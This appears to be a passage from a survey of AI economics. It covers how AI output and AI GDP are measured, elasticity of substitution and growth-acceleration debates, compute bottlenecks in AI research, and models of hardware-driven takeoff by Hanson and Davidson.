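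The price index for inference uses OpenRouter marketplace data on the lowest price per token in each of several tiers of model capability. It averages the monthly price changes across the tiers and counts a new tier only from its second month. The index falls 97 percent a year, so each year a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens of the same quality. But the length of models' answers to benchmark questions also grew by a factor of 2.2 a year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives about 16, equivalent to a price fall of 94 percent a year.

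For training, they multiply physical compute by 2.83, Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of the yearly gain from better algorithms. They use physical compute here because the estimate leaves out cheaper hardware, whereas token prices already reflect it. The growth factors for 2025 are

inference: 2.42 × 15.9 = 38.5

training: 3.14 × 2.83 = 8.9

Inference output grew 3,754 percent and training output grew 788 percent. The headline figure for AI output growth, 2,271 percent, is the simple average of the two.

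A plain average gives great weight to the faster-growing half. The Fisher index, which BEA uses to combine quantities, would give the geometric mean of the two growth factors here, because spending is split equally in both years. That mean is 18.5, or growth of about 1,750 percent. The assumed split matters less than the choice of formula. If only 40 percent of compute went to inference, the plain average would be about 1,970 percent.

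### Replacing the inference deflator

Zhu's index gives a very different result for inference. Its monthly movements from February to December 2025 add up to a fall of 0.81 in logs, so a dollar bought 2.25 times as much at the end of the year as in January. Neither paper combines the two sets of figures, but with Zhu's price change, inference output in 2025 would have grown by a factor of

2.42 × 2.25 = 5.4

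instead of 39. Zhu's 95 percent interval, 0.22 to 1.33, gives a range of 3.0 to 9.2. With Korinek and McKelvey's training estimate and plain average, growth in total AI output would drop from 2,271 percent to about 620 percent.

The substitution is rough because Zhu measures the price change between January and December, while Korinek and McKelvey compare all of 2025 with all of 2024. Zhu's index is also a price per token and, unlike theirs, does not correct for longer answers. The table therefore shows both indices with and without the 2.2-fold correction.

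| Price index | Inference growth, no correction for length | Inference growth, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey | 85-fold | 39-fold |
| Zhu | 5.4-fold | 2.5-fold |

The corrected growth of 2.5-fold in Zhu's index is hard to believe. Physical compute grew 3.1-fold, so each operation would have produced less useful output than the year before, despite better algorithms. The correction may understate growth because it treats longer answers only as an added cost, although they often contain the reasoning that makes a model more capable. Zhu's equal weights probably also understate how fast prices fell.

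Korinek and McKelvey's index has the opposite problem. It follows the cheapest model in each tier, but they apply it to all inference spending, including spending on expensive models. A customer who kept using a costly model did not get 16 times as much for each dollar. Customers who switched to better models at similar prices, as many did in 2025, did gain, but not necessarily 16-fold. Inference output probably grew between 5-fold and 39-fold, and the available price data cannot narrow that range much.

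### AI GDP and its base year

Korinek and McKelvey also estimate what they call AI GDP. They imagine all data centers and AI laboratories on an island that sells AI services to the rest of the economy and buys electricity and labor from it. The island's GDP is the value of its final products minus these purchases. New models count as final products because they are investments. For 2025, in billions of dollars, the sum is

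109.6 (training) + 164.4 (AI services) − 11.9 (electricity) − 11.3 (labor) = 250.7

after rounding. Airlines in the United States have revenues of about the same size. AI GDP is an estimate of what the island's output was worth, and much of it never appeared in anyone's sales. The revenue from AI services is 1.5 times the imputed cost of inference compute, and it is more than twice Bontadini and colleagues' estimate of worldwide revenue. A likely reason for the difference is that Korinek and McKelvey include AI that companies use internally or give away. That is useful in a measure of production, since free chatbots otherwise leave no trace in revenue.

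One estimate of real AI GDP values each year's output at 2023 prices. By this measure, output rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $1.1 trillion in 2024 and $31 trillion in 2025, about the size of the US economy. At current prices, 2025 output was worth $251 billion.

The AI output of 2025 would have cost $31 trillion at 2023 prices. Nobody would have bought that much at those prices. Companies use AI to summarize emails or check routine code because it costs almost nothing, and they would have stopped long before the bill reached trillions of dollars.

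With 2025 as the base year, the same index gives a completely different picture. AI GDP in 2025 is then $251 billion, and in 2023 it was

$250.7 billion ÷ 744 = $0.34 billion

The growth factor is 744 in both cases, but the 2025 level is either $31 trillion or $251 billion. Only the growth rate is meaningful, so the $31 trillion should not be compared with the rest of the economy.

The AI sector's growth rate is difficult to convert into a contribution to GDP growth, because the result depends heavily on the formula when a sector grows this fast. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all quality improvements passed directly into final output, they would have added at most 4 percentage points to US growth in 2025. AI GDP was about 0.3 percent of US GDP (roughly $30 trillion) in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. Multiplying the 2024 share by the sector's growth of 2,658 percent gives about 9 points.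 Multiplying the average of the 2024 and 2025 shares by the growth in logs, which allows for the falling price during the year, gives about 2.

### Objections and replies

The economist Timothy Taylor objects in *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (Conversable Economist, 2026) that a 2,000 percent rise in quality-adjusted output does not mean AI became that much more valuable to its users. More speed and power may be worth a lot up to a point and little beyond it. The same issue arises with the official price index for computers, which fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, though few people in 2018 wanted a 2005 computer at a quarter of its old price.

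Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. They say their figures measure productive capacity, which may not benefit people in proportion, and that growth would be extraordinary even if they had somewhat overstated the quality gains. The recalculation with Zhu's index supports the second point, since 620 percent is still far above growth in almost any other industry. But both indices rely on benchmarks, so both could be far off if test scores have little to do with useful work.

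The assumption of constant rental rates is also doubtful. Based on SemiAnalysis' figures for one-year contracts, the rent of an H100 fell about 20 percent a year between early 2023 and October 2025. If the rents of all chips had fallen that fast, spending in 2025 would have grown 94 percent instead of 142 percent, and the price of a unit of compute would have fallen 38 percent instead of 23 percent. Inference output would have grown 31-fold instead of 39-fold. The error would be in the opposite direction in 2026, when rents rose.

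They also assume that sellers' profit margins stayed the same. This matters because they divide the cost of computing by an index of the prices customers pay. If a seller's gross margin falls from 60 to 40 percent, its price falls by a third even though its technology has not changed, and the method records 1.5 times as much output. Korinek and McKelvey argue that margins on inference are positive but modest, which fits stable margins. But they say they know little about them, and a price war could easily reduce margins by as much as in this example.

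The changes to rents and margins have a small effect compared with the choice of price index. Together, they would lower the growth of inference output from 39-fold to about 21-fold.

A sector's share of GDP depends on the dollar value of its output, so these estimates don't imply that AI's share of the economy is growing at anything like 2,271 percent a year. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures for inference, quantity rises 38.5-fold while the price falls by a factor of 15.9, so the dollar value rises only 2.4-fold. Semiconductor output likewise grew enormously for decades while the industry's share of GDP stayed modest.

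Korinek and McKelvey likewise do not claim that errors in measuring AI noticeably distort GDP today. They expect this to change if AI replaces workers. Better chips helped people do their jobs, so the gains were limited by the number of people and the hours they worked. An AI system that does the whole job competes with a worker's wage instead of an older model's price, so its own price might stop falling so quickly. Growth in AI output would then show up in GDP. This is a forecast that cannot be tested with their production figures.

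### Watching income shares and rental prices

Bontadini and colleagues propose two measurements that would show whether AI is spreading through the economy. One is the share of income that goes to the owners of AI capital, meaning software, trained models, data and computing. The other is the rental price of that capital, or what it costs to use one unit of it for a year. In a simple model in which companies minimize costs, the two are linked by

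log(AI capital income ÷ labor income) = constant + (σ − 1) × log(wage ÷ rental price)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labor. Cheaper AI raises the income of AI's owners relative to that of workers if σ is above one, and lowers it if σ is below one.

Suppose the rental price falls 38.5 percent a year, the rate of Bontadini and colleagues' price index, and wages rise 4 percent. With σ at 1.5, the ratio of AI capital income to labor income grows about 30 percent a year. With σ at 0.5, it shrinks about 23 percent a year, even though companies use more AI. With σ at 1, it does not change. A flat income share could therefore mean that companies are ignoring AI or that they are adopting it quickly as it gets cheaper. The rental price helps to tell these cases apart, but a low price alone does not establish that companies are using AI.

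A company that owns its AI capital has no rental bill, so economists calculate an implicit one:

rental price = purchase price × (required return + depreciation + expected fall in relative price)

The preliminary draft subtracts the last term, but its definitions imply that the term should be added, since an owner needs compensation for capital that loses value. The error has little effect on the estimated trend, because if the expected rate of price decline is steady, the rental price falls as fast as the purchase price with either sign.

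Cloud computing distorts both measurements. Suppose a hospital pays $10 million in wages, earns $0.2 million from AI systems it owns, and spends $0.8 million on AI through the cloud. The cloud bill counts as an intermediate input, so the hospital's AI capital income is 2 percent of its wages. If it owned all the equipment, the figure would be 10 percent. The missing income appears in the cloud company's accounts. AI then seems concentrated in the industry that produces it, although hospitals and other customers use it too.

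Bontadini and colleagues would add payments for cloud AI back to the capital income of the companies that use it. The 2025 accounting rules treat some long leases of dedicated hardware similarly, but not the pay-as-you-go services through which most companies buy AI. Statisticians would need data on each industry's AI spending, which Highfill and Samuels list among the most urgent gaps in the American accounts.

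Even with better data, the income share would be hard to interpret. A few large developers make most of the investment, so the national figure mainly reflects their behavior. Their profits may also come from a lack of competition, which would raise the share without any increase in AI use.

The choice of rental price matters too. In 2026, rents for many AI chips rose while the token prices businesses paid fell. Someone who used chip rents would conclude that AI capital was becoming more expensive and expect companies to adopt it more slowly. Bontadini and colleagues use the price of AI services, adjusted for capability, because that is what companies outside the AI industry pay.

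## Economic theory and statistical tests of growth from cheaper computing

The formula that links AI's income share to its rental price also bears on whether a steady fall in the price of computing speeds up economic growth. So far, cheaper computing has not done so. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but productivity has not risen by anything like that factor. American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years. Much of the disagreement about whether AI will change this concerns the elasticity of substitution between computing and everything else.

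### From a falling price to a cost share

Suppose an economy produces output Y from computing, C, and all other inputs, L, which are mostly labor:

Y = [a × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The number a sets how useful computing is, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other inputs, producers use σ percent more of it per unit of the others. Economists call the function CES, for constant elasticity of substitution.

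Let p be the price of a unit of computing and w the price of a unit of other inputs. Producers minimize their costs when the last dollar they spend on computing adds as much output as the last dollar they spend on anything else. This requires

C ÷ L = [a ÷ (1 − a)]^σ × (w ÷ p)^σ

Multiplying both sides by p ÷ w turns the quantities into spending. If s is computing's share of all costs, then

s ÷ (1 − s) = [a ÷ (1 − a)]^σ × (w ÷ p)^(σ−1)

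As with AI's income share, cheaper computing raises the cost share if σ is above one and lowers it if σ is below one.

The share also determines how much the economy gains from cheaper computing. Suppose computing makes up 1 percent of all costs and its relative price falls by 0.4 a year in logs, about the rate at which AI chips have improved since 2023. Average costs then fall by 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4 percent a year, which adds about 0.4 percentage points to growth. The table shows what happens if the price keeps falling at that rate.

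| Elasticity of substitution | Cost share after 10 years | Cost share after 23 years | Added growth per year after 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 0.01% | 0.004 points |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.4 points |
| 1.5 | 6.9% | 50% | 20 points |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the gains soon fade. Even if computing became free, average costs would fall by only about 2 percent in total. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same fall in price lowers average costs by more each year, because computing makes up a growing share of them.

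The timing depends heavily on the elasticity. The share would reach half in 11 or 12 years if the elasticity were 2, but would take 115 years if it were 1.1. An economist who knew only that the elasticity was somewhat above one would therefore know little about when growth might speed up.

### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus, who measured two centuries of progress in computing, asked whether such an acceleration was under way. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), he defined a singularity as the point at which economic growth exceeds 20 percent a year.

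His model adds a feedback to the calculation above. Companies make computers and software out of the economy's own output, so more output allows more investment in them. If θ is capital's share of income,

growth of output = θ × (growth of capital's productivity + growth of capital) + (1 − θ) × growth of labor

With an elasticity above one, θ rises toward one. Output then grows about as fast as the capital that produces it, and that capital is also becoming more productive. In Nordhaus's simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers is constant, and capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year. Growth is ordinary for decades and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates here even though the rate of innovation never changes.

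Workers also do well in the simulation. Their share of income shrinks toward zero, but by year 80 their wages are growing 200 percent a year.

Nordhaus then compared six predictions of this model with American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labor is above one | It is close to one | Ambiguous | None |
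| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Failed | None |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose almost 0.5 points a year from 2000 | Passed | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Failed | None |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | It did, mainly through software and research | Passed | More than 100 years away |
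| Productivity speeds up in industries that use computers | No broad increase | Failed | None |

The last test checks for errors in official statistics. If statisticians missed some improvements in computers, those improvements would show up as higher productivity in the industries that bought the computers. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

The failed tests are good evidence that no acceleration had begun by 2015, but the projected dates are much weaker evidence of when one would begin. Nordhaus assumed that capital's share would rise by the same number of percentage points each year until it reached 80 percent, the level at which growth takes off in his simulation. In a CES model, the share rises slowly at first and then much faster. In the example with an elasticity of 1.5, computing's share rises from 1 to 2.7 percent in the first five years. At that constant pace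 it would take another 140 years to reach 50 percent, but in the model it takes another 18.

Capital's share of income is also an imprecise measure of computing, since it includes income from housing, minerals and small businesses. Nordhaus's data on information capital are more specific but predate the AI boom. He found that the share of computers and related equipment declined after 2000, though data center spending in the 2020s may well have reversed that decline.

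### The case for slow growth

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described what became known as the cost disease. When one industry improves quickly, its products become cheaper and its share of spending can shrink, while industries that hardly improve take up a growing share of the economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and suggest that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

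Coey (2025) illustrates the mechanism with an economy that produces only code and houses:

growth = code's share × growth in code + housing's share × growth in housing

If productivity in housing never improves, only the first term contributes to growth. Suppose code output per worker grows 50 percent a year. This adds 5 percentage points to annual growth while code is 10 percent of spending, but only half a point once code has become so cheap that its share has fallen to 1 percent.

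Nordhaus looked for this pattern in 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which implies an elasticity below one, but this lowered growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Computers were an exception. Their share rose from about 2.0 to 2.6 percent in the decade after 2000, consistent with an elasticity of 1.25.

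Nordhaus shows that even if consumers shifted their spending toward the fastest-improving products, growth could never exceed the rate of the fastest-improving industry. Growth can accelerate without limit only with substitution in production, where computing helps to make more computing.

Charles Jones of Stanford University explains the argument in terms of weak links, which are tasks that limit the output of a whole process. If a product requires ten tasks, each taking a tenth of the labor, and machines do five of them for free, workers can concentrate on the other five and produce twice as much. Automating nine tasks raises output tenfold. If engineers automate one task every decade, output grows about 1 percent a year in the first decade and 7 percent a year in the ninth. Jones therefore expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

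The example involves two elasticities of substitution, which Bontadini and colleagues distinguish. A machine may replace a worker perfectly within a task even if there is almost no substitution between tasks, because more software does not make up for a missing electrician. Overall growth can therefore be slow even when machines easily replace workers in many jobs.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate a model of this kind for the main sectors of the American economy. They find that capital's productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labor's. Automating a task that makes up 1 percent of costs therefore adds at least 0.03 percentage points to annual growth for as long as the task keeps that share. They attribute around half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future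 AI* (2026), a summary of their talk.

Jones and Tonetti's model assumes an elasticity between tasks below one, and its projections vary widely. In one, cited by Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, in which everything improves at the pace of Moore's law, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. An elasticity below one therefore does not rule out very fast growth for a time.

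Bontadini and colleagues estimate the elasticity more directly, using changes in prices and cost shares in nine industries and twelve countries, averaged over 1998–2007 and 2011–2019. Their estimates are 0.54 between capital and labor, 0.82 between digital equipment and software combined and all other inputs, and 0.39 between software alone and other inputs. When they project digital prices falling 10 percent a year, the digital share of costs shrinks and labor's share rises.

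These estimates favor the slow-growth case, but they describe technology from before the present AI boom and leave out much of what companies spend on cloud computing, which biases the elasticity downward. The projection is even less reliable. It applies the same estimated coefficients to prices far outside the range in the data, and as a result the digital share reaches zero within 30 years, which cannot happen in a CES model.

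Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached a low number without estimating an elasticity at all. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on them, much like the calculation for computing with a 1 percent cost share. He judged that AI could do about 20 percent of tasks in the American economy and that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With average cost savings of about 14 percent, the gain is

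0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

This is a 0.66 percent increase in total productivity over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu's inputs are out of date. The savings came from experiments with early chatbots and the 23 percent from a study of computer vision, while AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If companies automated 30 percent of all tasks and saved 40 percent on each, the same formula would give a gain of 12 percent over ten years, or more than a percentage point a year. The formula also omits new products and faster scientific research, so it is unsuited to testing claims that AI will transform the economy.

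### The case for fast growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then both at Epoch AI, gave the best-known reply in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They considered AI that can broadly replace human labor, which no earlier computer could do.

In standard growth models, companies can accumulate machines but not workers. If capital receives 35 percent of income, doubling the number of machines with the same workforce raises output by about 27 percent, and each further doubling is limited by the same shortage of workers. If AI can do the work of people, companies can double machines and AI workers together, which doubles output. A larger AI workforce also produces more inventions, which raise output further. Companies can then reinvest the larger output in more machines and AI workers, so each doubling can take less time than the one before.

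Erdil and Besiroglu found it plausible that economic growth would become about ten times as fast. They reviewed nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. But they did not think anyone could yet be highly confident that growth would accelerate this much.

On this view, the long history of cheap computing without faster growth is weak evidence about AI, because people still had to do the remaining tasks. Nordhaus similarly argues that going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit altogether. He also considers whether new human tasks will keep appearing, as they have in the past, and replies that truly superintelligent machines could automate tasks faster than people invent them.

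Some tasks may remain human because customers want a person to do them. Nordhaus mentions reading bedtime stories to children and choosing presidential candidates. If such tasks are essential and cannot use less labor, they limit how much output can grow, but the limit may be very high. In an economy with 100 equal tasks, automating 95 of them would raise output 20-fold. If that took 20 years, growth would average 16 percent a year, after which further progress on the 95 tasks could not raise output.

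The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to happen earlier. Past data on prices and spending cannot establish how soon that will happen. Fast growth would also require enough chips, energy and materials to build the AI workforce.

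### Compute and researchers in AI laboratories

A shortage of compute for experiments could hold back AI companies' progress even if AI systems did all the researchers' thinking. Suppose compute makes up two-thirds of a laboratory's research costs, and the laboratory gets unlimited free researchers but no more compute. In the CES model, its research effort can rise at most 1.5-fold if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 0.5, and at most 38-fold if it is 0.9. There is no limit if the elasticity is one or more.

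*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gave the first estimate of this elasticity. It used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from the data company PitchBook. Wages came from financial statements where available, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

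To price compute, they took the hourly rent of the GPU that each company was probably using, at the rate its cloud provider charged, and divided it by the number of operations the chip can perform in an hour. This gives a price per operation, adjusted for inflation. They then estimated

log(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and staff was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As compute became cheaper relative to staff, the companies used so much more of it per employee that the two look like very good substitutes.

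The second version of the model measures compute by how many experiments a laboratory could run near the size of its largest models, because a laboratory that trains larger models may also need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu made this change by adding each laboratory's training compute to the regression. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

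The same records can support both answers, as a hypothetical laboratory shows. Over a few years, the price of an operation halves and wages stay the same. The laboratory hires a third more staff and uses eight times as much research compute, or six times as much per employee. By the end, each model also uses eight times as much training compute.

If compute is measured in operations, the amount per employee rises sixfold as the price halves, so the elasticity is log 6 ÷ log 2, or 2.58. If it is measured in experiments, each experiment takes eight times as many operations at half the price, so its cost quadruples. The laboratory runs the same number of experiments as before, but 25 percent fewer per employee, so the elasticity is log 0.75 ÷ log 0.25, or 0.21. In both cases, the laboratory's spending on compute triples relative to its wage bill.

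Neither estimate is reliable, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for each company and year. They assumed that research compute was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of experiments constant, so the second estimate cannot measure how laboratories changed that number when costs changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but adding training compute changed the result, which should not have happened if the model were right.

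The first estimate also depends heavily on how the price of compute is calculated. An alternative method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the estimate moves from above one to below it. Restricting the data to 2020 and later gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, which is too imprecise to show whether the true value is above or below one.

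No better estimate seems to have appeared since. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive and lists no later ones. Future studies will also have to separate compute used to do researchers' work from compute used to test the results, because laboratories now buy some of their research labor in the form of compute. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

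*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers what happens if research tasks complement each other. In its model, greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If AI can do nine of ten tasks, for example, efficiency would speed up those nine and capability would automate the tenth. The model omits shortages of compute for training and experiments by design, so it cannot be used to answer Whitfill and Wu's question.

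Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition is

return to research × 6.5 × productivity gain per point > 1

The productivity gain is how much more research gets done when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs, both in logs. If both grow threefold a year, as assumed here, the return is one and the productivity gain has to exceed 15 percent. The actual gain, estimated from engineers' reports, is about 9 percent, which is below that threshold but has been increasing.

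That conclusion depends on the assumed growth rates. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, the threshold drops to just over 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more recent estimate of tenfold growth, which lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, and the condition is met. If efficiency grows threefold but research inputs grow fivefold instead of threefold, the threshold rises to 23 percent. Input growth is hard to calculate from spending because no existing price index suits AI research, where compute gets cheaper while wages don't fall.

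### Why a rising share cannot settle the debate

As in the invented laboratory, spending data alone cannot determine the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor. Suppose a company's spending on computing rises by 41 percent relative to its wage bill. If the relative price of computing halved, the elasticity is 1.5, and the company now uses 2.8 times as much computing per worker. If the price doubled, the elasticity is 0.5, and it uses 29 percent less. The accounts are the same in both cases, but cheaper computing would speed up growth more and more in the first and have a fading effect in the second.

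Knowing the price helps, but the usefulness of computing can change too. In the CES model, this is a change in a:

change in log(s ÷ (1 − s)) = (σ − 1) × fall in log relative price + effect of greater usefulness

Economists can observe the left side and, with a good index, the price, but that still leaves one equation with two unknowns. Nordhaus's estimate of the elasticity for all American capital from 1948 to 2014 therefore depends on what he assumes about technology. It is 1.08 if technology favors neither capital nor labor, and 0.66 if he allows a steady trend in favor of one of them.

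The problem is worse for AI, because its usefulness changes quickly and nobody agrees on its price. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI compute grew 142 percent in 2025. If total wages grew 5 percent, spending on AI compute rose 130 percent relative to wages. The table shows the elasticity that would follow if pay per hour grew 4 percent and the fall in price caused the whole increase in relative spending.

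| Price measure | Fall relative to wages, in logs | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 0.30 | 3.8 |
| Zhu's index of token prices | 0.85 | 2.0 |
| Korinek and McKelvey's index for inference | 2.81 | 1.3 |

The price of AI fell by all three measures, so the implied elasticity is above one for each. But better models would have attracted more spending even at constant prices. If that effect alone would have raised relative spending by 150 percent, the fall in price must have reduced relative spending, and the elasticity is below one for all three measures. For companies that rented chips by the hour in early 2026, when rents rose, the same method can produce a negative elasticity.

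Most of this spending also comes from AI developers, so it is weak evidence of how readily a hospital or a law firm replaces labor with computing. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, found no direct estimates of the elasticity between AI and labor for Latin America, so it tried values from 0.8 to 1.6. Within that range, AI's share could either shrink or grow.

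To measure the elasticity, researchers need price changes unrelated to how useful computing has become. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. Since this would be expensive, they also propose using AI agents instead of human researchers. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

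## Simulations and supply evidence on growth driven by hardware

The elasticity of substitution measures how companies respond to the price of computing, but not how fast the supply of computing can grow. Forecasts of very fast growth depend on both, because they assume AI will help build the chips, factories and power plants it runs on. Most simulations of this process assume that more spending quickly yields more hardware, while data on chip supply show several limits that take a long time to remove, even with more spending.

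### How the feedback loop works

AI developers spend the revenue from their systems' work on more chips, and chip makers spend theirs on more factories. The new chips run more AI systems, which earn more revenue. Any profitable industry expands this way until it runs short of something, often workers. The loop could go much further if AI also designed the chips, managed the factories and controlled robots on building sites, because industry could then grow without hiring people.

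The speed of the loop depends on how quickly a chip pays for the next one:

growth in chips = reinvested share × (yearly earnings per chip ÷ price per chip) − share of chips that wear out

Suppose a chip and its share of a data center cost $40,000 and earn $20,000 a year after running costs, and a quarter of all chips wear out each year. If the owners reinvest everything, the number of chips grows 25 percent a year. If better AI doubles the earnings, growth rises to 75 percent a year. But if chip makers can't keep up with demand and the price doubles too, growth falls back to 25 percent, and the extra revenue becomes profit for the chip makers.

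The loop explains only part of today's expansion. Cloud companies pay for many of their chips with borrowed money and profits from other businesses, and people still build the factories.

Computing capacity can also grow through better chip designs and better software. *GATE* (2025), a simulation by Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues at Epoch AI, combines all three sources in one equation. If C is effective compute, S is software efficiency, H is the operations per year that a dollar of hardware can perform, I is the money spent on new chips and δ is the rate at which chips wear out or become obsolete, then

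yearly change in C = C × growth rate of S − δ × C + I × H × S

Better software improves every chip a company has, while a better chip design improves only the chips it has yet to buy. Suppose a company has 100 old chips and is about to buy 50 more. Software that doubles efficiency would let all 150 do as much computing as 300 old chips do now. If the 50 new chips were twice as fast instead, the total would equal only 200 old chips, the same as if the company had bought 100 more chips of the old design.

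The three sources also take effect at different speeds. A developer can install new software on its machines almost at once. A new chip design spreads as owners replace old chips. At *GATE*'s depreciation rate of about 30 percent a year, roughly half the old stock is left after two years. A new chip factory starts production 1.6 to 2.2 years after construction begins.

Software therefore has a faster loop, in which AIs doing research improve the algorithms they run on. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, this loop can sustain itself only if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms, with the number of chips held constant. Estimates from past research don't settle whether this condition holds. The models below mainly cover the slower hardware loop.

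### Hanson's model and the price of computers

Around 2001 the economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, added machine workers to a standard growth model:

Y = A × (L + U)^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is general technology, L is human workers, U is machine workers, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, such as factories. U is zero while computers are too expensive for investors to buy machine workers. Once computers are cheap enough, investors buy as many machine workers as is profitable, and the human population no longer limits output.

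If h is the weight of human labor in production and c the weight of computers, steady growth is

growth of Y = (growth of A + h × growth of L + c × yearly fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − β − c)

Hanson set β at 0.5, growth in general technology at 1 percent a year and population growth at 1.5 percent, and let computer prices halve every two years, a fall of 0.347 a year in logs. Before the transition, h is 0.25 and c is 0.02, and the economy grows 4.3 percent a year. Afterwards, computers take over labor's weight, so h is zero and c is 0.27:

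(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.45

World output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Almost all of this comes from the falling price of computers, as the same equation shows with other price trends:

| Price of computers | Growth after the transition | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every two years | 45% | 18 months |
| Halves every four years | 25% | 2.8 years |
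| Stays constant | 4.3% | 16 years |

If computer prices stay constant, growth after machines can do every job is no faster than it was when computers did few jobs but kept getting cheaper. Replacing labor still raises growth somewhat, since growth with constant prices and human workers would have been 2.9 percent.

AI chips have recently been getting cheaper slightly faster than Hanson assumed, but his assumptions about supply are much less realistic. In his model, investors can get any number of machines immediately, the machines never wear out, and their price follows the same path regardless of demand. Chip rents rose in 2026 because all three assumptions were false.

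Keeping some jobs for people matters less. If customers insist on human service and human labor keeps a weight of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

Hanson also tried a version in which buying more computers lowers their price, because manufacturers gain experience. In this version, reducing the weight of human labor from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth keeps accelerating without limit. With a fixed price trend, the reduction to 0.241 cuts the doubling time only to 14 years. The result with learning by manufacturers is a poor basis for a forecast because it depends on the third decimal place of an uncertain number. Hanson relied on the fixed trend as the conservative choice.

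He defended his results partly by citing a projection from historical growth rates. The projection's median date for the world economy to start doubling every one to two years was about 2025, but that did not happen.

### Davidson's model and the share of chips used for training

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that training the stronger AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he considered a range from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

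Like Cotra, Davidson split growth in effective compute into spending, chip price-performance and software. In his simplest calculation, effective compute in the largest training run at first grows fivefold a year, partly because that run uses a growing share of the world's AI chips. Once the share can't rise further, growth drops to 2.5-fold a year. Growth over the whole period averages about half an order of magnitude a year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes about eight years. It would take less than six if the share could keep rising throughout, and ten if it could not rise at all.

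In a more detailed simulation, adding other bottlenecks lengthened the period to about 12 years. Letting AI speed up research and economic growth then shortened it to about five. When Davidson varied the assumptions at random, the median was about three years. One run in ten took less than 0.8 years and one in ten more than 12.5. The shortest periods mostly came from runs in which the gap was small and developers could quickly move many more chips to the largest training run.

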